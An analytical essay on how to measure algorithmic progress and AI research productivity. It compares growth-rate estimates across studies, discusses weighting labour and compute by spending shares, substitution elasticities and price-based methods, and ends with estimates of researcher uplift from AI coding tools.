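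Sampling error is a far larger problem than this discrepancy. The compute coefficient has a p-value of about 0.31, so its standard error is about as large as the coefficient. A rough 95% interval for compute's yearly contribution runs from −0.04 to 0.14, compared with a total of 0.083. The experiment is therefore consistent with compute explaining none or all of the gain. Like the ECI regressions without a date, the compute regression probably attributes some algorithmic progress to compute.

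Merali counts user learning as part of the residual, but random assignment should remove most of it, because people skilled at working with AI were as likely to get an old model as a new one.

If tenfold compute cuts log time by 0.0608, a further cut of 0.035 is equivalent to increasing compute by 0.57 orders of magnitude. In the same units as the other estimates, A therefore grew about 3.7-fold a year. This is close to the 3.5-fold growth that Whitfill and colleagues found using time horizons, though both figures have very wide intervals.

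In Merali's data, the amount of progress also depends heavily on the output measure. When the models did analysis and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute. When people did the same tasks with a model's help, their grades stayed near 4.35 whichever model they used, so by that measure there was no progress to divide between compute and algorithms.

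### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the estimates from lowest to highest. Ranges are 95% intervals unless marked otherwise. The ranges for the first two ECI rows also cover the differences between Llama families.

| Source | Output measure | What it covers | Yearly growth of A | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small runs | Loss | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.5-fold | – |
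| Gundlach | Time to a fixed loss | Small models on fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | – |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, largest runs | Loss, extrapolated | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1- to 2.5-fold | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | Mostly pretraining | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 |
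| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, converted | Task time | Models used by professionals | 3.7-fold | Very wide |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | ECI ability | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | ECI ability | Mostly pretraining | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
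| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | Benchmark index | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression with date | ECI ability | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The lowest come from small training runs, where innovations that help at large scale add little, and the speedrun also excludes improvements in data. Pretraining estimates exclude post-training by design. Estimates for all of training include the effect of post-training on benchmark scores but may miss some of its undisclosed compute, which would overstate the growth of A.

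Catch-up should usually be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower can train on the leading model's outputs and already knows that the goal is reachable. Scher suggests that catch-up rates are useful for predicting how soon a capability will spread to developers with smaller budgets. They are less useful for estimating how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing, which the first residual is meant to capture.

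The estimates may also differ because they cover different periods. The lower ones mostly use models from before 2024 and the higher ones include reasoning models, so A may have started to grow faster. But no study in the table applies one method to both periods with good data on compute, and a change of method can produce a gap just as large. *A Rosetta Stone* gives estimates from 2.7-fold to 20-fold on nearly the same data, depending on how the slope is estimated, and that range covers most of the table.

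Studies that measure different things can agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures: the threefold estimate for pretraining, a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last figure is for the cost of running models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. About threefold remained after the researchers restricted the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the fall in hardware prices. A method that makes a model cheaper to run does not necessarily make it cheaper to train, so this figure cannot confirm the pretraining estimate.

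Newer work has not narrowed the range. The latest estimate of the yearly rate in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's research, is Ho's, from February 2026. In October 2026, Tadepalli took the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies and noted that their estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

### Shares and yearly rates

Some of these studies report the share of progress due to algorithms and others a yearly growth factor for A. The share depends on compute as well:

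share = log growth of A ÷ (log growth of A + log growth of T)

If algorithmic efficiency and training compute both double in one year, algorithms account for half of that year's progress, measured in logs. If algorithmic efficiency triples the next year and compute grows tenfold, the algorithms' share falls to 32%, even though they improved faster than the year before.

In the pretraining data from 2012 to 2023, the share of progress due to algorithms is smaller in comparisons between later models. The more likely reason is that developers began to increase their compute much faster, not that researchers were running out of ideas. Ho and colleagues checked for a slowdown by letting the growth rate of A change at a cutoff year, and tried several cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. A grew at least slightly faster after every cutoff, though only the 2017 cutoff made a pronounced difference.

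Ho observed in early 2026 that capability had kept rising over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In such a year, the share of capability growth attributed to algorithms approaches 100%, even if algorithms improve no faster than before.

The same algorithmic share of progress can also correspond to different rates of growth in A. Algorithms account for 42% of progress in both the pretraining study's extrapolation and the consulting experiment. In the pretraining study, compute grew about 4.6-fold a year, so that share corresponds to threefold annual growth in A. In the consulting experiment, compute grew 6.1-fold a year, so it corresponds to 3.7-fold growth.

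Shares make the disagreement in the table look smaller than it is. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a 3-fold rate for A gives algorithms a 42% share, a 10-fold rate gives 60% and a 20-fold rate gives 67%. But after three years, a lab with the 20-fold rate would have eight times the A of a lab with the 10-fold rate, if both started at the same level. Forecasts of self-accelerating progress depend on the rate. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress sustains its own acceleration in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

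## Weighting inputs that have no market prices

The second residual compares the growth of A with the growth of research effort, R. A lab can count its researchers and its chips, but combining them into one index requires a weight for each. Solow took his weights from the shares of income that went to labour and capital. A lab doesn't sell research effort, so it has no research revenue to provide such shares. An analyst can instead use each input's share of research costs, if the lab divides its budget efficiently between them.

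### Why spending shares can equal elasticities

Suppose a lab wants a certain amount of research effort at the lowest cost, and buys each input Xᵢ at a price pᵢ. At the cheapest combination,

pᵢ = μ × ∂R/∂Xᵢ for every input

where ∂R/∂Xᵢ is the extra research effort from one more unit of the input and μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort. These are the first-order conditions. They mean that the last dollar spent on chips adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. If chips added more, the lab could move a dollar from staff to chips and get more research for the same money.

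Multiplying both sides by Xᵢ gives spending on that input. Dividing by total spending removes μ and leaves

share of input i = elasticity of input i ÷ sum of all the elasticities

Under constant returns to scale, raising every input by 1% raises R by 1%, so the elasticities sum to one and each input's share equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this assumption loses no generality here. R is an index with no natural unit, so if doubling every input would more than double the results, the analyst can put the excess into λ, the exponent on R in the research equation.

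A lab that spends $30 million on researchers and $70 million on experimental compute therefore has elasticities of 0.3 and 0.7. If its staff doubles and its compute quadruples, the log growth of R is 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.7 × 1.39 = 1.18, or 3.2-fold. The calculation assumes only that the lab minimises costs and can buy as much of each input as it likes at a given price. It does not need Solow's further assumption that the producer sells its product in a competitive market.

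### When labs can't buy freely

Chip buyers often can't get as many chips as they want. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year without buying enough compute to meet demand. Two Epoch AI researchers estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold.

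A lab that can't buy as many chips as it wants values its last chip at more than the price, so compute's share of spending understates its elasticity. If the lab in the example would have paid 50% more per chip, its compute is worth $105 million to it, and the elasticity is 105 ÷ 135, or 0.78. The same correction applies when a lab could earn more by using a chip to serve customers than the chip costs to rent, in which case the chip should be valued at the earnings the lab gives up by using it for research.

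Skilled researchers are also scarce, and hiring more of them can raise everyone's pay. Suppose the lab must raise all salaries by 0.5% to expand its staff by 1%. The extra staff then cost 1.5 times their own wages, and the lab will hire them only if they are worth that much. Researchers therefore count for $45 million instead of $30 million, and their elasticity is 0.39. If chips are also rationed as above, the ratio becomes 45 to 105 and the errors cancel, returning the elasticities to 0.3 and 0.7. An outsider can't tell whether this has happened.

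Stock-based pay makes the staff share hard to determine from company accounts. Sacra, citing Anthropic's securities filing, reports that the company's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 15% without stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, and −3% with them. The gap is about $3.1 billion on revenue of $17 billion. About $2 billion of it is charges for matching employees' donations, and most of the remaining $1.1 billion or so is presumably stock pay. An analyst who used the adjusted figures would leave that stock pay out of the cost of labour. Accounts also normally value shares at the date of the grant, although a researcher may have accepted the job because the shares seemed likely to rise. And labs may pay famous researchers partly to impress investors, in which case some of the staff budget buys no research.

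The share can still be right when a chip supplier has market power. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, can charge far more than its chips cost to produce, but a lab that takes the price as given will buy chips only until the last one is worth its price. The share would be wrong for a lab whose own orders move the price, or for a company such as Google that designs its own chips and records them at cost rather than at what other users would pay.

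### Budgets based on expectations

AI companies plan purchases far beyond what their current business could pay for. The largest labs now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and Cunningham and colleagues note that investors finance most lab budgets based on their expectations. Investor funding doesn't by itself invalidate the weights, because the first-order conditions concern how a lab divides its budget and hold whether the money comes from customers or investors.

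A lab may order data centres years before it uses them, so this year's compute bill reflects an old forecast of how useful compute would be. If the forecast was too high, the lab has more chips than it would now choose, and compute's share of costs overstates its elasticity.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that even when labs don't minimise costs, the shares still show what labs believe each input is worth. They call this a bound, but a belief about an input's value bounds the true value only if we know how wrong the belief can be. Scaling laws shaped all the leading labs. If the labs all overestimate the value of compute, they will all have high compute shares, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

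Tadepalli's model also assumes that a developer allocates labour and compute to maximise research output, and it leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Its forecasts therefore take efficient lab spending as given and do not test it.

### Weights that change within a year

Elasticities can change over time, and recent spending suggests that they have. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month. Twelve such doublings would increase this input 4,096-fold, so no single weight would be correct for the whole year.

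The usual solution in productivity statistics is the Törnqvist index, which averages each input's opening and closing shares:

log growth of R = Σ ½ × (opening share + closing share) × log growth of input

A hypothetical lab begins the year spending $35 million on researchers, $64 million on experimental compute and $1 million on research inference compute (K). Over the year, with prices unchanged, it doubles its spending on researchers, triples its spending on experimental compute and multiplies its spending on K by 60. The researchers' share of spending falls from 35% to 22%, experimental compute's share falls from 64% to 60%, and K's share rises from 1% to 19%.

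| Weights | Log growth of R | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Opening shares | 0.99 | 2.7-fold |
| Closing shares | 1.57 | 4.8-fold |
| Törnqvist, opening and closing shares averaged | 1.28 | 3.6-fold |
| Törnqvist, calculated monthly and chained | 1.17 | 3.2-fold |

If A grew at the same rate in both years, research productivity fell by 63% using the opening weights and by 79% using the closing ones. The yearly Törnqvist index lies halfway between the two in logs. It still overstates the growth of R, because it treats the share of K as rising in a straight line, when most of the rise came near the end of the year. Calculating the index monthly and adding up the results corrects this. At constant prices, the monthly index gives almost exactly the growth of total spending, which rose from $100 million to $322 million.

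No outsider can do this calculation for a real lab, since Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on K. A better formula also can't correct bad prices. If a lab gives its researchers unlimited free AI use, the closing share may be a poor measure of what the last query was worth.

### What labs spend on staff and compute

Ben Cottier and colleagues made an early estimate in a 2024 study for Epoch AI, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, about a third of the cost of training went to researchers' pay. The estimate covers the development of particular models, before AI agents used much of a lab's compute.

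Epoch AI has since broken down the spending of whole companies. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published when they went public in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
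|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Staff as a share of staff and R&D compute | at most 41% | 25% | 28% |

The last row is only a rough guide to the elasticity of research labour. Staff costs include salespeople and managers, which raises the staff share. R&D compute includes the final training of released models, which lowers the share and should be counted in T instead. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training at 23% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Excluding final training would bring the staff shares to about 30% and 31%.

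So the old figure and the new ones all suggest a labour weight of about 0.3, though the largest American labs could differ. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic, where it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3-fold a year at OpenAI.

### Assumed weights

Forecasters often choose weights by judgement. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that algorithmic research progresses in proportion to

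labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

and uses the formula to judge how much faster research at Anthropic would go if its staff really were four times as productive. The answer is 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times as fast. He also considers weights of 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, somewhat plausible. They give 2.6 times and 1.5 times. Greenblatt expects the formula to hold only while the inputs change by less than about 30-fold.

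Labour's weight of 0.55 is nearly twice its share in the spending data, but the two numbers measure slightly different things. Greenblatt's labour term represents everyone working faster. A lab can't buy that and can only hire more people, who must divide up the work and keep each other informed. Greenblatt thinks a larger staff is much less useful than a faster one. If doubling the headcount helped only as much as a 23% increase in everyone's speed, his formula would imply that a cost-minimising lab spends 27% of its research budget on staff, in line with the Chinese data. Spending shares are therefore a poor guide to the effect of AI tools that speed up each researcher, though a better guide to the effect of adding workers.

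The choice of weight matters little while both inputs grow at similar rates. If staff double in a year and experimental compute grows 3.3-fold, R grows 2.9-fold with a labour weight of 0.28 and 2.5-fold with a weight of 0.55. The choice matters much more if AI multiplies research labour while experimental compute stays the same.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Greenblatt's formula has fixed exponents, which means that labour's elasticity stays at 0.55 however scarce compute becomes. A more general function lets it change:

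R = (γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

E is experimental compute, L is labour and γ sets their relative importance. The new parameter, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. (It is unrelated to the S-shaped function in the benchmark equations.) The inputs are substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one. If they are complements, a shortage of either holds back research however much the lab has of the other. When σ equals one, the function reduces to fixed exponents.

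The table shows a lab whose labour starts with an elasticity of 0.3 and then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Growth in research effort | Labour's elasticity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.9-fold | 0.64 |
| 1 | 2.0-fold | 0.30 |
| 0.89 | 1.9-fold | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 0.04 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to a lab whose AI systems can do everything human researchers do but whose compute is fixed. If σ is above one, progress can keep accelerating as long as the return to research, λ ÷ β, exceeds one. If σ equals one, the return must exceed one divided by labour's weight, a threshold of 3.3 for a weight of 0.3 and 1.8 for Greenblatt's 0.55. If σ is below one, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill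 and Wu find that implausible, since even a fixed human staff would then produce ever faster progress.

To estimate σ, they again assume that labs minimise costs. The first-order conditions then imply

ln(E ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is high if a lab shifts strongly towards compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using. They took wages from financial statements where those existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour looked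 like strong substitutes.

The other specification replaces experimental compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models, which is proportional to E ÷ T. As training runs grow, a lab can run fewer such experiments with the same compute. This adds the log of training compute to the regression, and σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

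Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every lab used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI used close to nine times as much compute for research as for final training runs in 2024. A constant error would be harmless because the regression's constant would absorb it. But assuming a constant ratio means that E ÷ T, the key input in the second specification, never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

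The assumption also undermines the comparison between the two results. Since E is always T ÷ 3, training compute appears on both sides of the second regression. This nearly guarantees a good fit (R² is 0.98) and leaves little for the relative price to explain, whatever the true σ. Whitfill and Wu treat the change in σ as a sign that the first specification may be wrong, but with E constructed from T, the estimate would probably have changed even if that specification were right.

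The first result is fragile as well. Another way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below one, though Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Compute per employee and the relative price of labour both rose throughout the period, so anything else that raised compute per employee, such as easier access to investors' money, would look like substitution.

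### What the budgets suggest

Labs' budgets provide a simpler argument. In the model with raw compute,

spending on compute ÷ spending on staff = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^(σ − 1)

Compute has become much cheaper relative to staff. If σ were below one, compute's share of research spending should have fallen, yet labs now spend more on compute than on people. Unless something other than relative prices drove that change, raw compute and labour cannot be strong complements.

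This objection does not apply to the version based on large experiments. The price of an operation has fallen, but the number of operations in a frontier training run has risen faster, so a near-frontier experiment costs more than it used to. A lab has to spend more on compute to run the same number of experiments. With σ below one, spending shifts towards the input that has become more expensive, which here is experiments.

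The budgets are evidence against strong complementarity between labour and compute, but they can't show whether researchers need experiments that grow with the largest models. If small runs predict large ones well, a lab can get many useful experiments from a fixed supply of chips. The scale-dependent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues identified make such predictions harder.

### Measuring productivity from prices

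Economists can also calculate the residual from prices. In an economy where payments to capital and labour use up the whole value of output,

growth of output + growth of its price = Σ share × (growth of input + growth of its price)

and rearranging gives

residual = Σ share × growth of input price − growth of output price

This is the dual method. In the first worked example, output grew 3%, capital 4% and labour 1%, with a residual of 1%. If the shares stay constant, wages must have risen 2% and the return on a unit of capital must have fallen 1%, both relative to the price of output. With a weight of two thirds on wages and one third on the return to capital, these changes also give 1%. The two methods agree when the data are consistent, so a disagreement means some of the data are wrong.

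The best-known disagreement concerned East Asia. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young used input quantities to argue that the region's rapid growth came mostly from investment, more workers and better education. He estimated that TFP in Singapore grew only 0.2% a year between 1966 and 1990. Chang-Tai Hsieh used the dual method in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (2002). His estimates of TFP growth were close to those from quantities for South Korea and Hong Kong, but about 1 percentage point a year higher for Taiwan and more than 2 points higher for Singapore.

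Singapore's national accounts showed capital growing much faster than output. Without better technology, that should have driven down the return on capital, but Hsieh found that the return had stayed roughly constant. He concluded that the accounts probably overstated investment. The dual method is useful because it brings in separate evidence, but it can't show by itself which data are wrong, since returns on capital are also hard to measure.

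The attraction is even greater for AI, because companies publish their prices but keep their input quantities secret. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

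Some of that came from cheaper hardware. Roodman and Bye say that AI's price has fallen six times as fast as that of compute, which in logs implies that compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. If compute is the only cost of running a model, the dual residual is

ln 13 − ln 1.5 = 2.565 − 0.405 = 2.16

or about 8.7-fold a year.

Falling profit margins could account for much of the rest. With costs unchanged, a fall in gross margin from 80% to 40% would cut the price threefold and reduce one year's estimate from 8.7-fold to 2.9-fold. Margins can't shrink that much every year across a company's whole business, but each new level of performance may start with its own premium, and the data always include some recent levels. Prices fall 75-fold a year just after a level is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later, which Roodman and Bye suggest may reflect an early premium. Removing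 the effect of cheaper hardware from the slower rate leaves about 3.1-fold, close to the threefold figure for running costs from *The Price of Progress*. But the slower rate could be too low if developers put little effort into making old levels of performance cheaper.

One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors subsidise AI prices. A constant subsidy would lower the price of AI but not make it fall faster, so the objection applies only if the subsidy has grown as a share of cost. The price also covers only the cost of running a model. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheap to run. The dual calculation leaves out this extra training compute, which produced part of the saving, so its result is not an estimate of A.

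Prices can also help measure research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that the growth of R equals the growth of total research spending minus the growth of an input price index. Suppose spending triples, the price of compute, which makes up 70% of spending, falls by a factor of 1.5, and pay, which makes up the other 30%, rises 10%. The price index falls by 0.26 in logs, so R grows 3.9-fold. Adjusting only for pay would give 2.7-fold growth, and adjusting only for chip prices would give 4.5-fold. Nobody yet publishes a price index for AI research, and building one would require the same spending shares as before.

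### Asking managers and running experiments

Labs could estimate the elasticities without relying on their budgets. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If a manager says that doubling only the researchers would produce 1.2 times as much progress, labour's elasticity is ln 1.2 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.26.

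The third answer equals the product of the other two if the exponents are fixed. A larger answer suggests that the inputs are complements, and a smaller one that they are substitutes. But doubling the inputs produces only slight differences. Doubling both doubles R, and with a labour weight of 0.3, the separate answers multiply to 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and 2.1 if σ is 2.58. Few managers could judge hypothetical progress that precisely, so a survey would do better to ask about a tenfold change.

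A stronger test would be to assign research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their results. This would remove the bias in comparisons based on ordinary budgets, which depend on which projects a lab thinks most promising. Cunningham and colleagues expect such an experiment to be expensive and suggest that labs could cut the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. That version would measure how well AI agents can replace compute, but human researchers might replace it better or worse. Teams also learn from each other's results, so a team given little compute might still benefit from other teams' experiments. Near-frontier experiments are the hardest to randomise because a lab can afford only a few at a time.

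## Measuring research labour, including work done by AI

An index of research effort needs labour's growth rate as well as its weight. The easiest figure to find is a lab's total headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu found about the same pace at Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues were still relying on these figures in September 2026.

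Total staff includes salespeople, recruiters and lawyers as well as researchers. It grows at the same rate as the number of researchers if researchers stay a constant fraction of the total, as Whitfill and Wu assume. But a lab with a new product may hire salespeople faster than researchers. If total staff triples while the researchers' share falls from 50% to 40%, the number of researchers grows only 2.4-fold. With a labour weight of 0.3, using total staff would then overstate the growth of research effort by about 7%.

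In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track researcher headcount, which they consider relatively straightforward, and that outsiders estimate it from public sources. They also note that automation could lead companies to employ fewer researchers. Headcount would then fall while the amount of research work rose.

### Weighting workers by pay

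Headcount also treats a new graduate and a leading scientist as the same amount of labour. Statistical agencies face this problem in national accounts. They divide workers into groups, for example by education and age, and weight the growth of each group's hours by its share of total pay:

log growth of labour = Σ share of pay × log growth of the group's hours

By Solow's reasoning about wages, a group that earns three times as much per hour produces three times as much per hour. Subtracting the growth of total hours from the growth of wage-weighted hours leaves the effect of changes in workforce composition.

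Suppose a lab employs 100 senior researchers at $3 million a year each and 900 other technical staff at $500,000 each. Over a year, it hires 50 more senior researchers and triples its other technical staff. Headcount grows 2.85-fold, while the senior researchers' share of total pay falls from 40% to 25%. If each group's log growth is weighted by the average of its starting and ending pay shares, labour grows 2.4-fold. Headcount overstates the growth because most of the recruits joined the lower-paid group.

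The result depends heavily on how much the best-paid people earn, and AI companies have made some very large offers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If the senior researchers in the example earned $30 million each instead of $3 million, the same hiring would increase labour only 1.7-fold.

Pay on this scale can reflect real productivity. Epoch AI put Anthropic's research and development compute at $4.1 billion in 2025, so a researcher whose judgement made that compute 1% more productive would have been worth about $41 million that year. But this value depends on how much compute the researcher directs, and would double if the compute budget doubled, without any gain in skill. If the researcher's pay rose as a result, the account should record the increase as a higher price for labour rather than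 as more labour.

Bargaining also affects pay. A researcher with one offer may accept far less than the work is worth to the lab, while one with several offers can get nearly the full amount. Share gains distort pay further. If a researcher's $2 million of stock rises tenfold to $20 million, the increase reflects what investors think of the company. A lab might also pay $50 million for someone who would add $30 million worth of research, spending the other $20 million to keep that person away from a competitor.

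Using salaries alone would avoid some of these problems, but it would leave out most of the pay if Whitfill and Wu are right to assume that salary is 40% of total compensation. Their data cannot show changes in labour quality, because they treat all labour as identical and, where they lack financial statements, use the salary of one mid-level grade of scientist.

### AI systems as research workers

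The same kind of quality adjustment can apply to AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring their research work as

effective AI labour = K × C^γ

where K is research inference compute and C is capability, defined as e raised to the power of the ECI. More inference compute lets a lab run more copies of a model, and γ describes how much a better model is worth in extra copies. The rough estimates of γ run from 0.15 to 0.3. If models gain 15 ECI points a year, as in the baseline, each unit of inference compute therefore does between 9 and 90 times as much work after a year.

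That range is wide, which is one weakness. Another is the assumption that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli avoids by treating capability and efficiency separately.

If the lab minimises costs, the weight on AI labour is inference's share of research spending. One more ECI point then raises research effort by γ times that share. With a return to research of 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires each point to add about 15% to research effort. If γ is 0.3, inference would have to make up just over half of research spending. If γ is 0.15, even spending everything on inference would fall slightly short.

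*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a model released that July, reports that coding inference's share of the company's research compute rose 100-fold over six months. This is the best public clue to what labs actually spend on inference. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. If total research compute was growing threefold a year, the compute used for coding inference rose about 170-fold. Yet token use by AI agents at OpenAI rose only about 22-fold. The two figures may cover different groups of staff, because the company also describes growing use in sales, marketing and finance.

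OpenAI cautions that these figures do not measure research progress on their own, and growth accounting supports this. In a lab that divides its budget efficiently, moving a dollar from experiments to coding agents adds nothing to research effort, however fast inference's share of the budget grows. Research effort rises only if the total budget rises or each dollar buys more, as happens when models improve.

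Suppose a lab's budget and prices stay constant while inference rises from 0.1% to 10% of research spending over six months, and its models gain 7.5 ECI points. Adding up the monthly gains, with γ between 0.15 and 0.3, gives only a 2% to 5% increase in research effort.

That could be far too low if the models crossed a threshold. An agent that fails at every large coding task is worth almost nothing, while a slightly better one that succeeds may save a researcher a week, and the formula doesn't capture this jump. Economists have a similar problem valuing new goods, such as the first mobile phone, because they have no earlier price to compare. A more direct approach is to measure researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output.

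### From merged code to researcher uplift

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for research. He presents the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

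Kwa treats a researcher's output as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, meaning its exponents are fixed. The exponent β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI, which Kwa assumes is one half. If AI increases the amount of code eightfold but does not help with anything else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. By this measure, AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.83 times as fast at everything.

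Fixed exponents are a strong assumption, so Kwa also lets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work vary. (This elasticity, σ, is separate from the one between labour and experimental compute.) Researchers then choose how to divide their time, and the eightfold increase can arise in different ways.

| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
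| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it and more on other work, so producing eight times as much code requires an enormous speed-up. If they are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. In both cases the uplift stays close to 2.83.

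The data also rule out very strong complementarity. If σ were zero, other work would be a strict bottleneck. Researchers could at most double their other work by giving up coding entirely, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

The agreement between the three rows is partly a coincidence. To a first approximation, changing σ from 1 changes the log of the uplift by

β × (1 − β) × (−ln M + (ln M)² ÷ 2) × (σ − 1)

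where M is the increase in code. The third factor is zero when M equals e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. If code had risen 40-fold, the same three values of σ would give uplifts of 3.6, 6.3 and 11. The method therefore becomes much less reliable as AI writes more code.

Even for an eightfold increase, the uplift depends heavily on the share of their time researchers spent coding. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. Shares of 30% and 70% would give uplifts of 1.9 and 4.3, a far wider range than in the table.

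The other main uncertainty is how much of the new code is useful, since some of it may be longer without doing more. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (a 95% interval). Dividing by a central value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's increase from 8-fold to 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this adjustment with a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. He doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent rise, because code per person jumped from 2.5 to 5.8 times the earlier level within one quarter, when AI was already writing most of the code.

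Researchers may also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, sometimes because coding with AI is fun. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it might have very little value. Adjusting for both would leave a roughly 2.5-fold increase, for which Kwa's basic formula would give an uplift of 1.6.

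Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. This could be too low, because he assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. But the case for an uplift above 2 depends on a single measure of output, and Rush's modest corrections bring the estimated uplift below 2.

### Surveys, trials and task counts

Companies can also ask researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Counting large speed-ups on tasks they would otherwise have skipped would overstate the tool's value. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower.

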